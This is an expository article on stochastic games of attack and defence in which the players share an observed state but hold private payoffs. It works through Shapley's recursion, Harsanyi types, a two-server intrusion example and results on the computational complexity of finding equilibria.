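# Stochastic games of attack and defence with private payoffs and a shared observed state

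## Stochastic games and the contest between attacker and defender

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, is a mathematical model of players who meet repeatedly while their surroundings change in response to what they do. At each stage, the game is in some state and every player picks an action. The state and the actions together determine each player's payoff at that stage and the probability of each possible next state. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and economists, biologists and computer scientists have used it since. Around 2000, network security researchers began using it to describe the contest between an intruder and a network's defender.

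An attacker and a defender may both know which machines the attacker controls, while the defender does not know what the attacker wants from them. A stochastic game with a shared observed state and private payoffs models this situation. Both players see the state at every stage, and at least one of them has payoffs that only it knows.

### The parts of the model

Sylvain Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* defines the game by a set of states, the actions open to each player in each state, stage payoffs and transition probabilities. If the attacker chooses action a and the defender chooses action b in state z, each player earns their own stage payoff r(z, a, b), and the next state is z′ with probability p(z′ | z, a, b). This probability depends only on the current state and actions, so the state must include anything from the past that affects what can happen next. For example, if a stolen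 password makes later attacks easier, the model needs a state in which the attacker holds the password.

Since play goes on for many stages, each player needs a way to add up its payoffs. Players usually use a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for every stage the player has to wait for it. A stream of payoffs r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is then worth r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + …, and a payoff of 1 at every stage forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9. We can read δ as how patient the player is, or as the probability that the contest lasts another stage, because a game that ends with probability 1 − δ after each stage has the same expected total. Sorin multiplies the sum by 1 − δ so that the weights add up to one, which does not change how strategies compare.

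A strategy is a complete rule for play, with an instruction for every history of states and actions that the player might see. A pure strategy prescribes one definite action each time. A mixed strategy leaves the choice to chance, with probabilities that the player sets. (Strictly, a player with a mixed strategy draws a whole pure strategy at random before play starts, and a rule that randomises afresh at each stage is a behavioural strategy. Sorin points out that Kuhn's theorem makes the two interchangeable as long as players remember what they did and what they knew.)

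A stationary strategy is much simpler. It assigns each state one set of probabilities over the player's actions, so the player needs no memory of how the game got there. This becomes a drawback once payoffs are private, because a defender with a stationary strategy makes no use of what the attacker's past choices suggest about its aims.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected total payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. If each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The scientific background to the economics Nobel Prize (2005) describes the Nash equilibrium as the most central solution concept in non-cooperative game theory. To work out an equilibrium, a player must be able to work out the opponent's best responses, which requires knowing the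 opponent's payoffs.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss. General-sum games drop this requirement. A zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has a value, the expected discounted total that each side can guarantee whatever the other does. Real attacks are seldom zero-sum. A thief who copies a customer database may sell it for far less than the theft costs the owner, and Galinkin (2021), in the survey *Information Security Games*, points to fights in which the costs to both sides exceed anything either could win. Some researchers still assume a zero-sum game because it lets them use powerful optimisation methods.

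The assumption that the defender's loss equals the attacker's gain has an odd consequence when payoffs are private. A defender that does not know the attacker's gain does not know its own loss either.

Most of these objects are familiar from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from trial and reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches the terms used in the two fields: a strategy is a policy, a payoff is a reward, and the discount factor δ is usually γ. A stochastic game with only one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in a changing environment.

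### What a player may not know

A player may not know the current state, the opponent's past actions, or the opponent's payoffs. Each kind of missing information requires different mathematical methods.

In the standard model, the players know the initial state, learn each other's actions after every stage, and see the new state before they choose again. *Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) also assumes that both players observe the current state. Sorin describes two main ways researchers have relaxed these assumptions. Some keep the state public but give each player only a signal about what the other did. Others hide the state from at least one player, and then the usual method of solving the game, which treats each stage as a small game with a known value for the rest of the game, no longer works. A separate chapter by Sorin, *Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information*,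 gathers partial results on games with an unseen state, most of them about zero-sum games in which one side lacks information.

Games with unknown payoffs have their own literature, and its terms overlap with those used for stochastic games. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, reserved "incomplete information" for players who lack facts about the rules of the game, such as each other's payoff functions. He used "imperfect information" for players who have only missed some earlier move, whether by an opponent or by chance. Writers on stochastic games also use "incomplete information" for an unseen state, as in the title of Sorin's chapter.

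Galinkin applies a similar distinction to computer security. A defender who knows which machines the attacker has infected has perfect information, and a defender who does not know the attacker's objective has incomplete information. The survey then classifies stochastic games as games of imperfect information because nobody can be sure which state an action will lead to. In the standard definition, however, both players see each state once the game reaches it, so the label does not fit the games treated here.

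Those games combine features that theorists used to study separately. In *Symmetric Incomplete Information Games as Stochastic Games*, Sorin contrasts stochastic games, where players know the state but it changes, with games of incomplete information, where the state stays the same and some players know it only in part. A game with a shared state and private payoffs has a component of each kind. Both sides can see the list of compromised machines, which changes from stage to stage, but the defender cannot see the intruder's aim, which is fixed before play starts.

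This description fits an intruder whose foothold the defender has found but whose purpose the defender doesn't know. Galinkin divides an attack into access (getting onto the target), persistence (staying there) and action (accomplishing the objective). A defender who discovers a backdoor has caught the attacker at the persistence step. The same backdoor could serve someone who wants to copy files, encrypt them for ransom, or use the machines to attack somebody else. The intruder's identity also matters. In *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, a study of 5G networks and their successors, Farooq and Zhu (2026) associate state-sponsored attackers with espionage and disruption, and criminal groups with ransomware or with floods of traffic that knock a service offline.

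The shared state is nonetheless a strong assumption. Many intruders go unnoticed for a long time, and an intruder who does not know the defender is watching is playing a different game from one who does. Security researchers have mostly assumed less visibility. Of the twelve models that Galinkin sorts by what the players know, only one has a defender who sees the attacker's position but not its aim. In that model, by Luo and colleagues, an administrator tries to predict the attacker's next move. A shared state is most plausible late in an incident, when the defender has mapped the intrusion and the intruder can tell that someone is cutting off its access.

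### The two-server example

A very small game has all these features. An attacker has broken into a network with two servers, A and B. At each stage the attacker hits one server and the defender guards one. A hit succeeds if the server is unguarded. Otherwise it fails, and with probability c the defender expels the attacker. The state is either "inside" or "expelled", and both sides always see the state. Expulsion is permanent, and payoffs are zero from then on.

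| While the attacker is inside | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker hits A | Hit fails; expulsion with probability c | Hit succeeds; attacker stays inside |
| Attacker hits B | Hit succeeds; attacker stays inside | Hit fails; expulsion with probability c |

So the transition probability from "inside" to "expelled" is c when the two choices match and zero when they differ. "Expelled" is an absorbing state, meaning that no action by either player can change it. Each choice of c and the payoffs for the "inside" state defines a different game.

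Suppose the defender always guards A and a failed hit earns the attacker nothing. An attacker who gains anything from B should then hit B at every stage, which carries no risk of expulsion. An attacker who values only A never gains anything. A defender who does not know the attacker's payoffs therefore cannot tell whether this defence is useless or perfect.

Suppose both sides choose by tossing a fair coin at every stage, which is a stationary mixed strategy. Their choices match half the time, so the chance of expulsion is c/2 per stage. If c is 0.2, the attacker survives each stage with probability 0.9 and stays for ten stages on average. Let g be the attacker's average earnings from a stage spent inside. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted total is g/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3g. Without any risk of expulsion, the total would be 10g. Even in this small game, the risk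 of expulsion nearly halves the value of access.

The example also distinguishes observing the state from observing the actions. In the standard version, both sides learn after each stage which server the attacker hit and which the defender guarded. Suppose instead that the defender sees only the state. If it guarded A against the coin-tossing attacker and sees that the attacker is still inside, it can lower its estimate that the hit was on A from 50% to about 44%. The state alone gives the defender very little information. Seeing the hits gives it much more, although an attacker who knows that the defender is watching may choose its hits with that in mind.

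### Origins

Shapley (1953) defined stochastic games in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe his model as the first general dynamic model of a game. It had two players with exactly opposed interests, finitely many states and actions, and a positive chance at every step that play would stop, whatever the players did. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, Shapley showed that every such game has a value and that both players have optimal stationary strategies, and gave a procedure for finding them.

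Later work removed the restrictions one at a time. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966) studied games that never end, and Mertens and Neyman proved that such games have a value even without discounting if their states and actions are finite. Arlington Fink proved that stationary equilibria also exist in general-sum games with many players, a result that *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* cites alongside Shapley's. In all of this work, the players knew each other's payoffs.

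Harsanyi took up the case in which players do not know each other's payoffs. He saw the obstacle as an infinite regress. My best action depends on what I think your payoffs are, what you think mine are, what I think you think mine are, and so on without end. He avoided the regress by imagining that a lottery with known odds sets the payoffs before play begins, and that each player sees only part of the result. He read a first version of the paper at a conference in Princeton in April 1965 and revised it after discussions with the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, among others.

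Aumann and Maschler were then working on arms control. The Princeton firm Mathematica had a contract with the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Sorin's *Reviews and Comments* recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn brought together a group that also included Harsanyi. Aumann (1995), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, describes the problem as gradual disarmament. Neither side knew what an agreement would be worth even to itself, because it was unsure of the other's arsenal and weapons technology.

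Their reports of 1966 to 1968, some written with Richard Stearns, combined Harsanyi's idea with the theory of repeated games. Chance picks one game from a finite family, the players may learn something about which one it is, and they then play it repeatedly, watching each other for clues. The main difference from a stochastic game is that the state never changes. The reports were not published as a book until 1995. Before then they circulated as hard-to-find typescripts, but Sorin, who had to get copies from a colleague in 1978, observes that researchers were already citing and building on them.

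Galinkin traces the use of games in computer security to Paul Syverson, who in 1997 suggested stochastic games as a way to reason about "good" and "evil" nodes in a network. David Burke's 1999 master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology applied repeated games with incomplete information to information warfare, but his model had no changing state. Lye and Wing (2002), in *Game Strategies in Network Security*, included a changing state by modelling an attacker and the administrator of a small network as players in a general-sum stochastic game. They addressed hidden information only by remarking that the attacker may have several objectives that the administrator does not know. The equilibrium they computed takes both sides' payoffs as given.

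## How private payoffs enter the model

Harsanyi's lottery replaces the unknown payoffs with a chance event that the player did not see. Game theorists in the 1960s already had methods for such events, so a defender who does not know what the attacker wants can still look for an equilibrium.

### Harsanyi's step

In Harsanyi's approach, a player who lacks some fact about the game assigns probabilities to the possibilities and maximises expected payoff. The missing fact may not appear to be about payoffs. For example, a defender might not know whether the intruder has a tool that works against server B. The defender can treat this uncertainty about options as uncertainty about payoffs by supposing that every intruder has the tool, but that for some of them the payoff from using it is so low that they would never use it.

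Harsanyi summarizes everything a player privately knows, about its own payoffs and about the other side, in a label called the player's type. A lottery draws one type for each player from a joint probability distribution, the prior. Both players know the prior, but each sees only its own type. Harsanyi also describes the lottery as drawing the players themselves from populations. For example, the intruder might be drawn from a population of thieves and saboteurs. The defender knows the proportion of each, and the intruder knows which it is.

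The players now know all the rules, and the defender has only failed to see one move, so Nash equilibrium applies again. A strategy must include a plan for every type the player could have been, because the defender's best response depends on what a thief and a saboteur would each do. The economist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that each type could count as a separate player. The thief and the saboteur would both choose strategies, and the lottery would then decide which of them takes part. Harsanyi treats the two versions as essentially equivalent and each as unrealistic in some way, since Selten's includes players who never take part and his own includes a player who briefly does not know its own payoffs.

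The lottery reproduces the original situation only if each player's beliefs, given its type, match the common prior conditioned on that type. A thief, for example, must assign each possible defender the probability that the prior gives that defender when the attacker is a thief. In the notation of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games*, the condition is p_i(· | t_i) = π(· | t_i), where p_i(· | t_i) is the belief of player i when its type is t_i and π is the prior.

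### The model in full

With the lottery added, a stochastic game has ten parts: G = (Z, X, Y, p, K, L, π, r_att, r_def, δ). The two-server example uses two attackers with different aims, taken from *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). One wants money and looks for payment details, while the other wants to disrupt operations and heads for a computer that controls physical equipment. Server A holds the payment records and server B runs the machinery.

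| Part | Symbol | In the two-server example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared states | Z | "Inside" and "expelled"; play starts inside |
| Actions | X, Y | Attacker hits A or B; defender guards A or B |
| Transitions | p | Expulsion with probability c if the choices match |
| Attacker's types | K | Thief, saboteur |
| Defender's types | L | One type only |
| Prior | π | Thief 50%, saboteur 50% |
| Payoffs | r_att, r_def | A successful hit earns the thief 3 on A and 1 on B, the saboteur 1 on A and 3 on B; a failed hit earns 0; the defender loses what the attacker gains |
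| Discount factor | δ | 0.9 |

Only the payoffs depend on the attacker's type. If saboteurs were also harder to expel than thieves, the transitions would depend on the type too, and the state itself would give evidence about the type.

At stage t, let h_t = (z₁, a₁, b₁, …, a_{t−1}, b_{t−1}, z_t) be the public record, which lists every state so far and every past action. An attacker of type k knows (k, h_t), and a defender of type ℓ knows (ℓ, h_t). A strategy maps each such pair to a probability distribution over actions. In the two-server game the defender has only one type, so it knows only the public record, while the attacker also knows k.

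Each stage inside allows four pairs of actions, so by stage 6 there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible records that end with the attacker still inside. A complete strategy for the attacker needs two instructions for each record, one for a thief and one for a saboteur. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having the attacker track only the current state and the defender's current belief about the attacker's aim, which are enough for optimal play.

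### Whose payoffs, and for how long

In Zhang and colleagues' model, only one player has private information about payoffs. *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information* (Ziliotto, 2021) gives both players a type and lets the zero-sum payoff depend on both types. The two-sided version is more realistic because real intruders often do not know what an hour of downtime costs their victim, but even the one-sided version is harder to analyse than the problems it combines.

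An ordinary stochastic game has a uniform value, a number that each side can nearly guarantee with a single strategy in every sufficiently long game. So does a repeated game in which one player knows the payoffs and the state never changes. A game that combines private payoffs with a changing state may not have one. *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (2008) cites an example that Sorin published in 1984, in which only one player knows which of two stochastic games is being played and no uniform value exists. Ziliotto proved that in absorbing games, where play can leave only one state, the informed player still has a single strategy that works in every sufficiently long game. The two-server game is an absorbing game, so only the uninformed defender may lack such a strategy, and only when it does not know how long the contest will last. With a known discount factor, the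 value exists.

Chance can draw the types once or redraw them at every stage. In the two-server game it draws them once, so a thief at stage 1 is still a thief at stage 50, and every hit is evidence about later hits. If chance instead redrew the type at every stage from a prior that the defender knows, the defender would learn nothing about the next hit from earlier ones. That version suits a defender who faces a new attacker at each stage.

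A player's aim can also change during play. In *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (2015), types follow random processes that the players' actions can influence. If the intruder swaps between two aims with probability 0.1 after each stage, a defender who is certain of facing a thief and learns nothing more should be 90% sure one stage later, 82% sure after two, and about 55% sure after ten. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) shows the same effect in general form. While the informed player reveals nothing, the other side's belief moves towards the long-run distribution, so what it has learned about a changing aim does not last.

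The modeller must also choose whether the two players' types are independent. Ziliotto draws them independently. Harsanyi's framework also allows correlated types, and *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* (2014) draws the types jointly. Correlation is plausible in security because attackers choose their victims. Suppose some defenders would suffer most from losing A and others from losing B, and that thieves mostly pick firms whose payment records matter. Let the prior probability be 40% for a thief facing an A-defender, 40% for a saboteur facing a B-defender, and 10% for each of the other two pairings. The A-defender then starts out 80% sure that it faces a thief, and the B-defender only 20% sure. The attacker doesn't know which of these beliefs its opponent holds.

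### What each side sees during play

The public record above includes past actions, and the defender's belief about the attacker's type depends heavily on them. Suppose thieves hit A 80% of the time, saboteurs hit B 80% of the time, c is 0.2, and the defender has just guarded A. If it sees a hit on A, its belief that the intruder is a thief rises from 50% to 80%. If it sees only that the intruder is still inside, the belief falls to about 47%, because a thief was more likely to have been expelled. Had it guarded B and seen only that the intruder was still inside, the belief would have risen to about 53%. An attacker who did not see which server the defender guarded therefore cannot tell whether the defender's belief is 47% or 53%.

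Payoffs can reveal even more than actions. In the zero-sum version of the two-server game, a successful hit on A costs the defender 3 if the attacker is a thief and 1 if it is a saboteur, so the defender could infer the attacker's type from its own loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that neither player observes any payoff during the game. In *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, the players learn their payoffs only at the end, and *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (2020) keeps that rule.

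The assumption that a defender does not see its own losses is odd for a company whose factory has stopped, but less odd for stolen data, whose cost may surface months later. It matters only where a player's payoff depends on the opponent's type, as it must in a zero-sum game where the opponent's aim is hidden. If the defender's loss depends only on the state, the actions and its own type, the defender can calculate the loss from what it already knows, so observing it adds no information.

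### Beliefs about beliefs

Harsanyi's lottery assigns each player a type, which includes a belief about the other player's type. Because that type also includes a belief about the first player's type, a short list of types can represent endless layers of beliefs about beliefs.

Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, has a small example. Ann and Bob each have a private fact, which is either a or b, and each has two possible types. Four rows are enough:

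| Type | What this type believes about the other player |
| --- | --- |
| Ann 1 | Certain that Bob's fact is a and that he is Bob 1 |
| Ann 2 | 30% that Bob's fact is a, 70% that it is b; certain that he is Bob 2 |
| Bob 1 | 50% that Ann's fact is a and she is Ann 2; 50% that it is b and she is Ann 1 |
| Bob 2 | Certain that Ann's fact is b and that she is Ann 2 |

Ann 1 is certain that Bob thinks her fact is equally likely to be a or b. At the next level, she is certain that Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that she is 70% confident his fact is b. We can continue to any level without adding a row.

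Harsanyi's method of representing players' beliefs by types gives up no realism in principle. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, showed that infinite hierarchies of beliefs fit into a Bayesian game, and that a game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any such game. Siniscalchi describes a single universal set of types that contains every hierarchy in which the players' beliefs are coherent and all the players are certain of this. In practice, a model with only two types for the attacker does lose a good deal of realism.

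When only the attacker's payoffs are hidden, the only belief to track is the defender's belief about the attacker's type. The attacker already knows the defender's payoffs. It has also seen everything the defender has seen, and in equilibrium it knows what the defender expects each type to do, so it can calculate the defender's belief. The defender knows this, so there is no further uncertainty about beliefs. The analysis is nearly as simple when both players have private types that are independent, because each player's belief about the other then depends only on the public record. Ziliotto's proof uses this by defining a new game whose state, which both players observe, combines the two beliefs and the shared state.

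If the police tell the defender something about the attacker, and the attacker doesn't know what they said, the attacker still knows its own payoffs but can no longer work out the defender's belief. *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* describes games of this sort as having incomplete information on "one and a half side", and cites an example by Sorin and Shmuel Zamir that has no uniform value even though its payoffs never change.

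### Stochastic Bayesian games

A more general form comes from research on autonomous agents that must deal with others they have never met. In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) combined Shapley's states with Harsanyi's types in what they called a stochastic Bayesian game. It has any number of players, a set of states (some of which end the game), transition probabilities, and a set of types for each player. At every stage, the types are drawn at random and each player learns its own. The players then act, each receives a payoff that depends on the state, the actions and its own type, and the game moves to the next state.

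In a stochastic Bayesian game, a player's type includes its payoffs and a rule that assigns probabilities to its actions after any history. We can think of a type as a program that runs the player and may learn. In the two-server game, the modeller chooses the thief's payoffs and the equilibrium determines the thief's behaviour. In a stochastic Bayesian game the modeller may specify both, so the model can include opponents who play badly or by habit. The agent need not know the probabilities with which types are assigned. For the case where every player knows them, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy define a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each type of each player maximises its expected payoff given the probabilities of the other players' types. Their formula counts only the current stage's payoff, so it must be extended for players who care about future payoffs.

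Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call a type distribution pure if it gives one combination of types probability 1, and mixed otherwise. Chance draws types at every stage, so players can change type during the game if the distribution is mixed. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had used a mixed distribution in experiments with human subjects, who might switch between several simple ways of playing. To reproduce Harsanyi's single draw of types, chance must pick a pure distribution before play, and the opponent must not see which one. The two-server game then fits the model, with "expelled" as the state that ends the game.

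### When the state itself is hidden

Much security research assumes that the players know the payoffs but that the state is hidden from at least one of them. The game in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) has three states: no intrusion, an intrusion under way, and the end of the game. The attacker sees everything. The defender knows the cost per stage of an intrusion and the reward for stopping one, but has to keep updating its estimate of the probability that one is under way, using a weighted count of alerts from a detection system.

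The two kinds of game are formally closely related. We can include the attacker's type k in the state, so that the full state is (z, k) and the defender sees only z. *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Kartik and Nayyar, 2019) lists games in which one player knows the state and the other sees a coarser version of it among the cases its general model covers. Games with private payoffs are distinguished by the fact that k never changes.

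The evidence also differs. An alert is evidence of an intrusion because of how the sensor works, whereas a hit on A is evidence of a thief only because thieves hit A more often than saboteurs do, and a thief can choose to hit A less often. When neither side sees the state and both receive the same signals, as in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014), the players' shared belief about the state depends only on past actions and those signals, not on the players' strategies.

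Treating a state as shared when it isn't can significantly hurt the defender. Suppose that guarding takes some effort, so the defender stands down whenever its sensor reads "expelled", and that the sensor wrongly reads "expelled" in 10% of the stages that the thief spends inside. Otherwise each side chooses its action by tossing a fair coin, and c is 0.2. With a perfect sensor, the thief earns 1 per stage on average, which gives the discounted total of about 5.3 found earlier. With the faulty sensor, it earns 1.1 per stage and its chance of expulsion falls from 10% to 9%. This raises the total by 15%, to about 6.1, even though the thief does nothing to exploit the error.

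Earlier models, including Lye and Wing's, let both players see the true state. *A stochastic game model with imperfect information in cyber security* (Shiva, Roy and colleagues, 2011) gives the defender a sensor with a known probability of error, keeps the game zero-sum, and calculates the defender's best strategy in equilibrium. A defender who uses the strategy for perfect information is not in equilibrium, and the attacker can get a higher payoff. The paper's simulations gave the same result. Assuming that the defender knows the error rate is generous, since a defender rarely learns how many intrusions it missed. *On a Generic Security Game Model* (2018) extends this to a sensor that can mistake the true state for any of several others.

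In Shiva and colleagues' model, the defender knows the attacker's payoffs throughout. If the payoffs were hidden too, misreading the state would also distort the defender's inferences about the attacker's aim.

### Where the prior comes from

In practice, a prior over attacker types is a guess, because nobody knows what share of intruders are saboteurs. Albrecht and colleagues, citing a conversation with Selten, report that the early controversy over Bayesian games centred on the assumption that players know the true distribution of types beforehand.

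Harsanyi has a decent answer for the defender's own decision, which is that a player uses its best estimates exactly as it would use known frequencies. The defender must divide its guarding between A and B even if it refuses to name a prior. Small errors in the prior also do little harm in the zero-sum case. Ziliotto notes that when the discount weights add up to one, the value changes by at most the largest stage payoff times the total change in the prior's probabilities. So a defender who plays the best strategy for a slightly wrong prior gives up at most twice that amount.

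The assumption that the attacker knows the defender's guess is harder to justify. An attacker can track the defender's belief only if it knows the initial belief, and intruders do not see the defender's risk assessment. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi argued for analysing a situation as if a common prior existed unless there are special reasons not to. He also showed that such a prior is essentially unique when it exists, but this is not evidence that real opponents share one. Selten's version, with a separate player for each type, works even without a common prior, though the modeller must still specify what each type believes.

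The defender's prior can also leave out the real attacker's type. Suppose the intruder is a spy who wants to stay unnoticed on both servers for a year. If the prior covers only thieves and saboteurs, it gives the spy probability zero, and Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero however long the defender watches.

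## When both sides act at the same time

Two moves count as simultaneous if each player chooses before learning the other's choice. A defender who places a guard in the evening and an intruder who picks a target at three in the morning move simultaneously, as long as the intruder cannot tell where the guard is. The game is different if one side can watch the other or commit to a plan in advance. For now, suppose both sides know all the payoffs and the game is zero-sum, as in Shapley's original model.

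### Shapley's recursion

A one-stage zero-sum contest is a matrix game. The attacker picks a row, the defender picks a column, and the defender pays the attacker the entry where the row and column meet. Such a game always has a value if the players may randomise. We write val[M] for the value of a matrix M.

Now suppose the contest goes on, and suppose we somehow knew V(z′), the value of playing on from each possible next state z′. Then the current stage would also be a matrix game. Each entry would be the stage payoff plus the discounted value of wherever the game goes next, so the values must satisfy

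V(z) = val[ r(z, a, b) + δ Σ p(z′ | z, a, b) V(z′) ] for every state z,

where the sum runs over the next states z′.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so Shapley starts from any guess for V, such as zero everywhere, and puts it into the right-hand side. This gives a new V, and he repeats the step with each new V. If the first guess is zero, the result after n rounds is the value of a contest that stops after n stages.

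If no entry of a matrix game changes by more than e, its value changes by at most e, because each player can keep its old strategy and do at most e worse. Two guesses that differ by at most e in every state produce matrices whose entries differ by at most δe, since the transition probabilities add up to one. Each round therefore shrinks the largest gap between two guesses to at most δ times its previous size, so only one V satisfies the equation, and the rounds converge to it from any starting guess.

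The same equation implies that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. Suppose the attacker, in each state, plays its optimal mixed strategy for that state's matrix, with the true V in the entries. Whatever the defender does, even if it uses the full history of play, the attacker's expected payoff at this stage plus δ times the expected value of the next state is at least V(z). Applying this repeatedly over n stages, the attacker's expected discounted payoff is at least V(z) minus δⁿ times the expected value of the state reached, and that last term shrinks to zero as n grows. A mirror-image argument covers the defender.

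### The two-server example, solved

Let a successful hit on either server give the attacker 1 and the defender −1, with δ = 0.9 and c = 1/2. "Expelled" has value zero, so we only need to find V, the value of being inside. If the choices match, the attacker earns nothing and stays with probability 1/2, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × V = 0.45V. If they differ, it earns 1 and is certain to stay.

| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
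| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker hits A | 0.45V | 1 + 0.9V |
| Attacker hits B | 1 + 0.9V | 0.45V |

The two servers are interchangeable, so each side chooses either one with equal probability. The value is the average of the two kinds of entry, V = 0.5 + 0.675V, which gives V = 0.5/0.325, or about 1.54. Starting from zero, the first three rounds give 0.5, 0.84 and 1.07, and the tenth gives 1.51. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by 0.675, which is faster than the guaranteed 0.9 because the chance of expulsion also discounts the future. If the defender could never expel the attacker, the value would be 5.

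Suppose the defender knows that it faces the thief, who earns 3 from server A and 1 from server B. The recursion then gives a value of about 2.59. The defender guards A 66% of the time, but the thief attacks A only 34% of the time. The thief mostly attacks B, although B is worth less to it, because the defender is usually guarding A.

### When the interests are not exactly opposed

Without the zero-sum assumption, each player has its own payoff matrix in every state. The resulting game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the recursion no longer has a single value to carry back to the previous stage. A stationary equilibrium still exists, as Fink and Masayuki Takahashi each proved in 1964.

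Xiaotie Deng and colleagues use simple tools in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* to prove that an equilibrium in stationary strategies exists. Their rule takes any pair of stationary strategies and, in each state, shifts probability towards actions that would do better than the current mix. Suppose a player chooses between two actions with equal probability, and always choosing the first in that state would raise its expected total by 0.2. The rule changes the probability of the first action to (0.5 + 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or about 58%. It leaves a pair unchanged exactly when no action in any state offers an improvement, in which case the pair is an equilibrium. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one pair unchanged.

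Such a pair is a Markov perfect equilibrium because the strategies depend only on the state and are best responses from every state. It remains an equilibrium when players may use the whole history. If the opponent's strategy is stationary, a player faces a single-agent decision problem with discounted payoffs, and can do as well using only the current state as using the whole history.

A game in which both sides act at the same time can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose an attacker can encrypt the servers or withdraw, while the defender can cut the power or keep them running. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff and then the defender's.

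| | Defender keeps running | Defender cuts the power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker encrypts | 3, −3 | −1, −5 |
| Attacker withdraws | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for the attacker to encrypt and the defender to keep the machines running, since cutting the power halfway through would ruin the data. It is another for the attacker to withdraw and the defender to cut the power, since the defender gets its machines back clean. In a third, both sides randomise. If the attacker follows the first equilibrium and the defender follows the second, the result is the worst outcome for both. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where any optimal strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other.

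### How hard the equilibria are to find

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of this problem with a class called PPAD, which covers certain searches for something that must exist. Its model problem is End of the Line, in which two small circuits describe a very large directed graph. One circuit computes the vertex after any given vertex, and the other computes the vertex before it. No vertex has more than one edge in or one edge out, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated points. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. Another end must exist, but walking along the path may take a number of steps exponential in the size of the circuits.

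A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Nobody has proved that fast algorithms for such problems are impossible. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-stage, two-player game is PPAD-complete. A one-stage game is a stochastic game with one state and δ = 0, so solving stochastic games is at least as hard. Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium of a stochastic game is also PPAD-complete, so adding states and future stages does not put the problem in a harder class.

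A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium. A shared random device recommends an action to each player, and neither player would gain by deciding, before seeing the recommendation, to ignore it. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium quickly in a one-stage game. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, however, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved that finding a stationary one in a stochastic game is PPAD-hard, even with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed tolerance for error.

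The proof turns a circuit into a game. A few states represent each gate, and the probability of an action in a state represents the number on a wire. The payoffs and transitions are chosen so that any approximate equilibrium approximately satisfies every gate. Only one player acts in each state, so the random device has no simultaneous actions to correlate, and a coarse correlated equilibrium of this game is a Nash equilibrium.

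This left open whether the hardness came from the alternation of control. In July 2026, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that it did not, because the problem is still PPAD-complete when both players affect the payoffs but only one moves the state, as when an administrator's repairs change the network and an intruder's probing does not. The problem becomes easy under further restrictions, for example if the game is zero-sum or if the player who moves the state does not affect payoffs within a stage.

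Both groups have two versions of their theorem. If the equilibrium must hold from every state, the hardness needs no extra assumption. If it need only hold on average over the starting states, an equilibrium can get away with misbehaving in a few rarely visited places, and the corresponding gates may fail. Hardness at a fixed tolerance then depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, that satisfying all but a small constant fraction of a circuit's gates is still PPAD-hard. (Without the conjecture, the proofs work only for a tolerance that shrinks as the game grows.)

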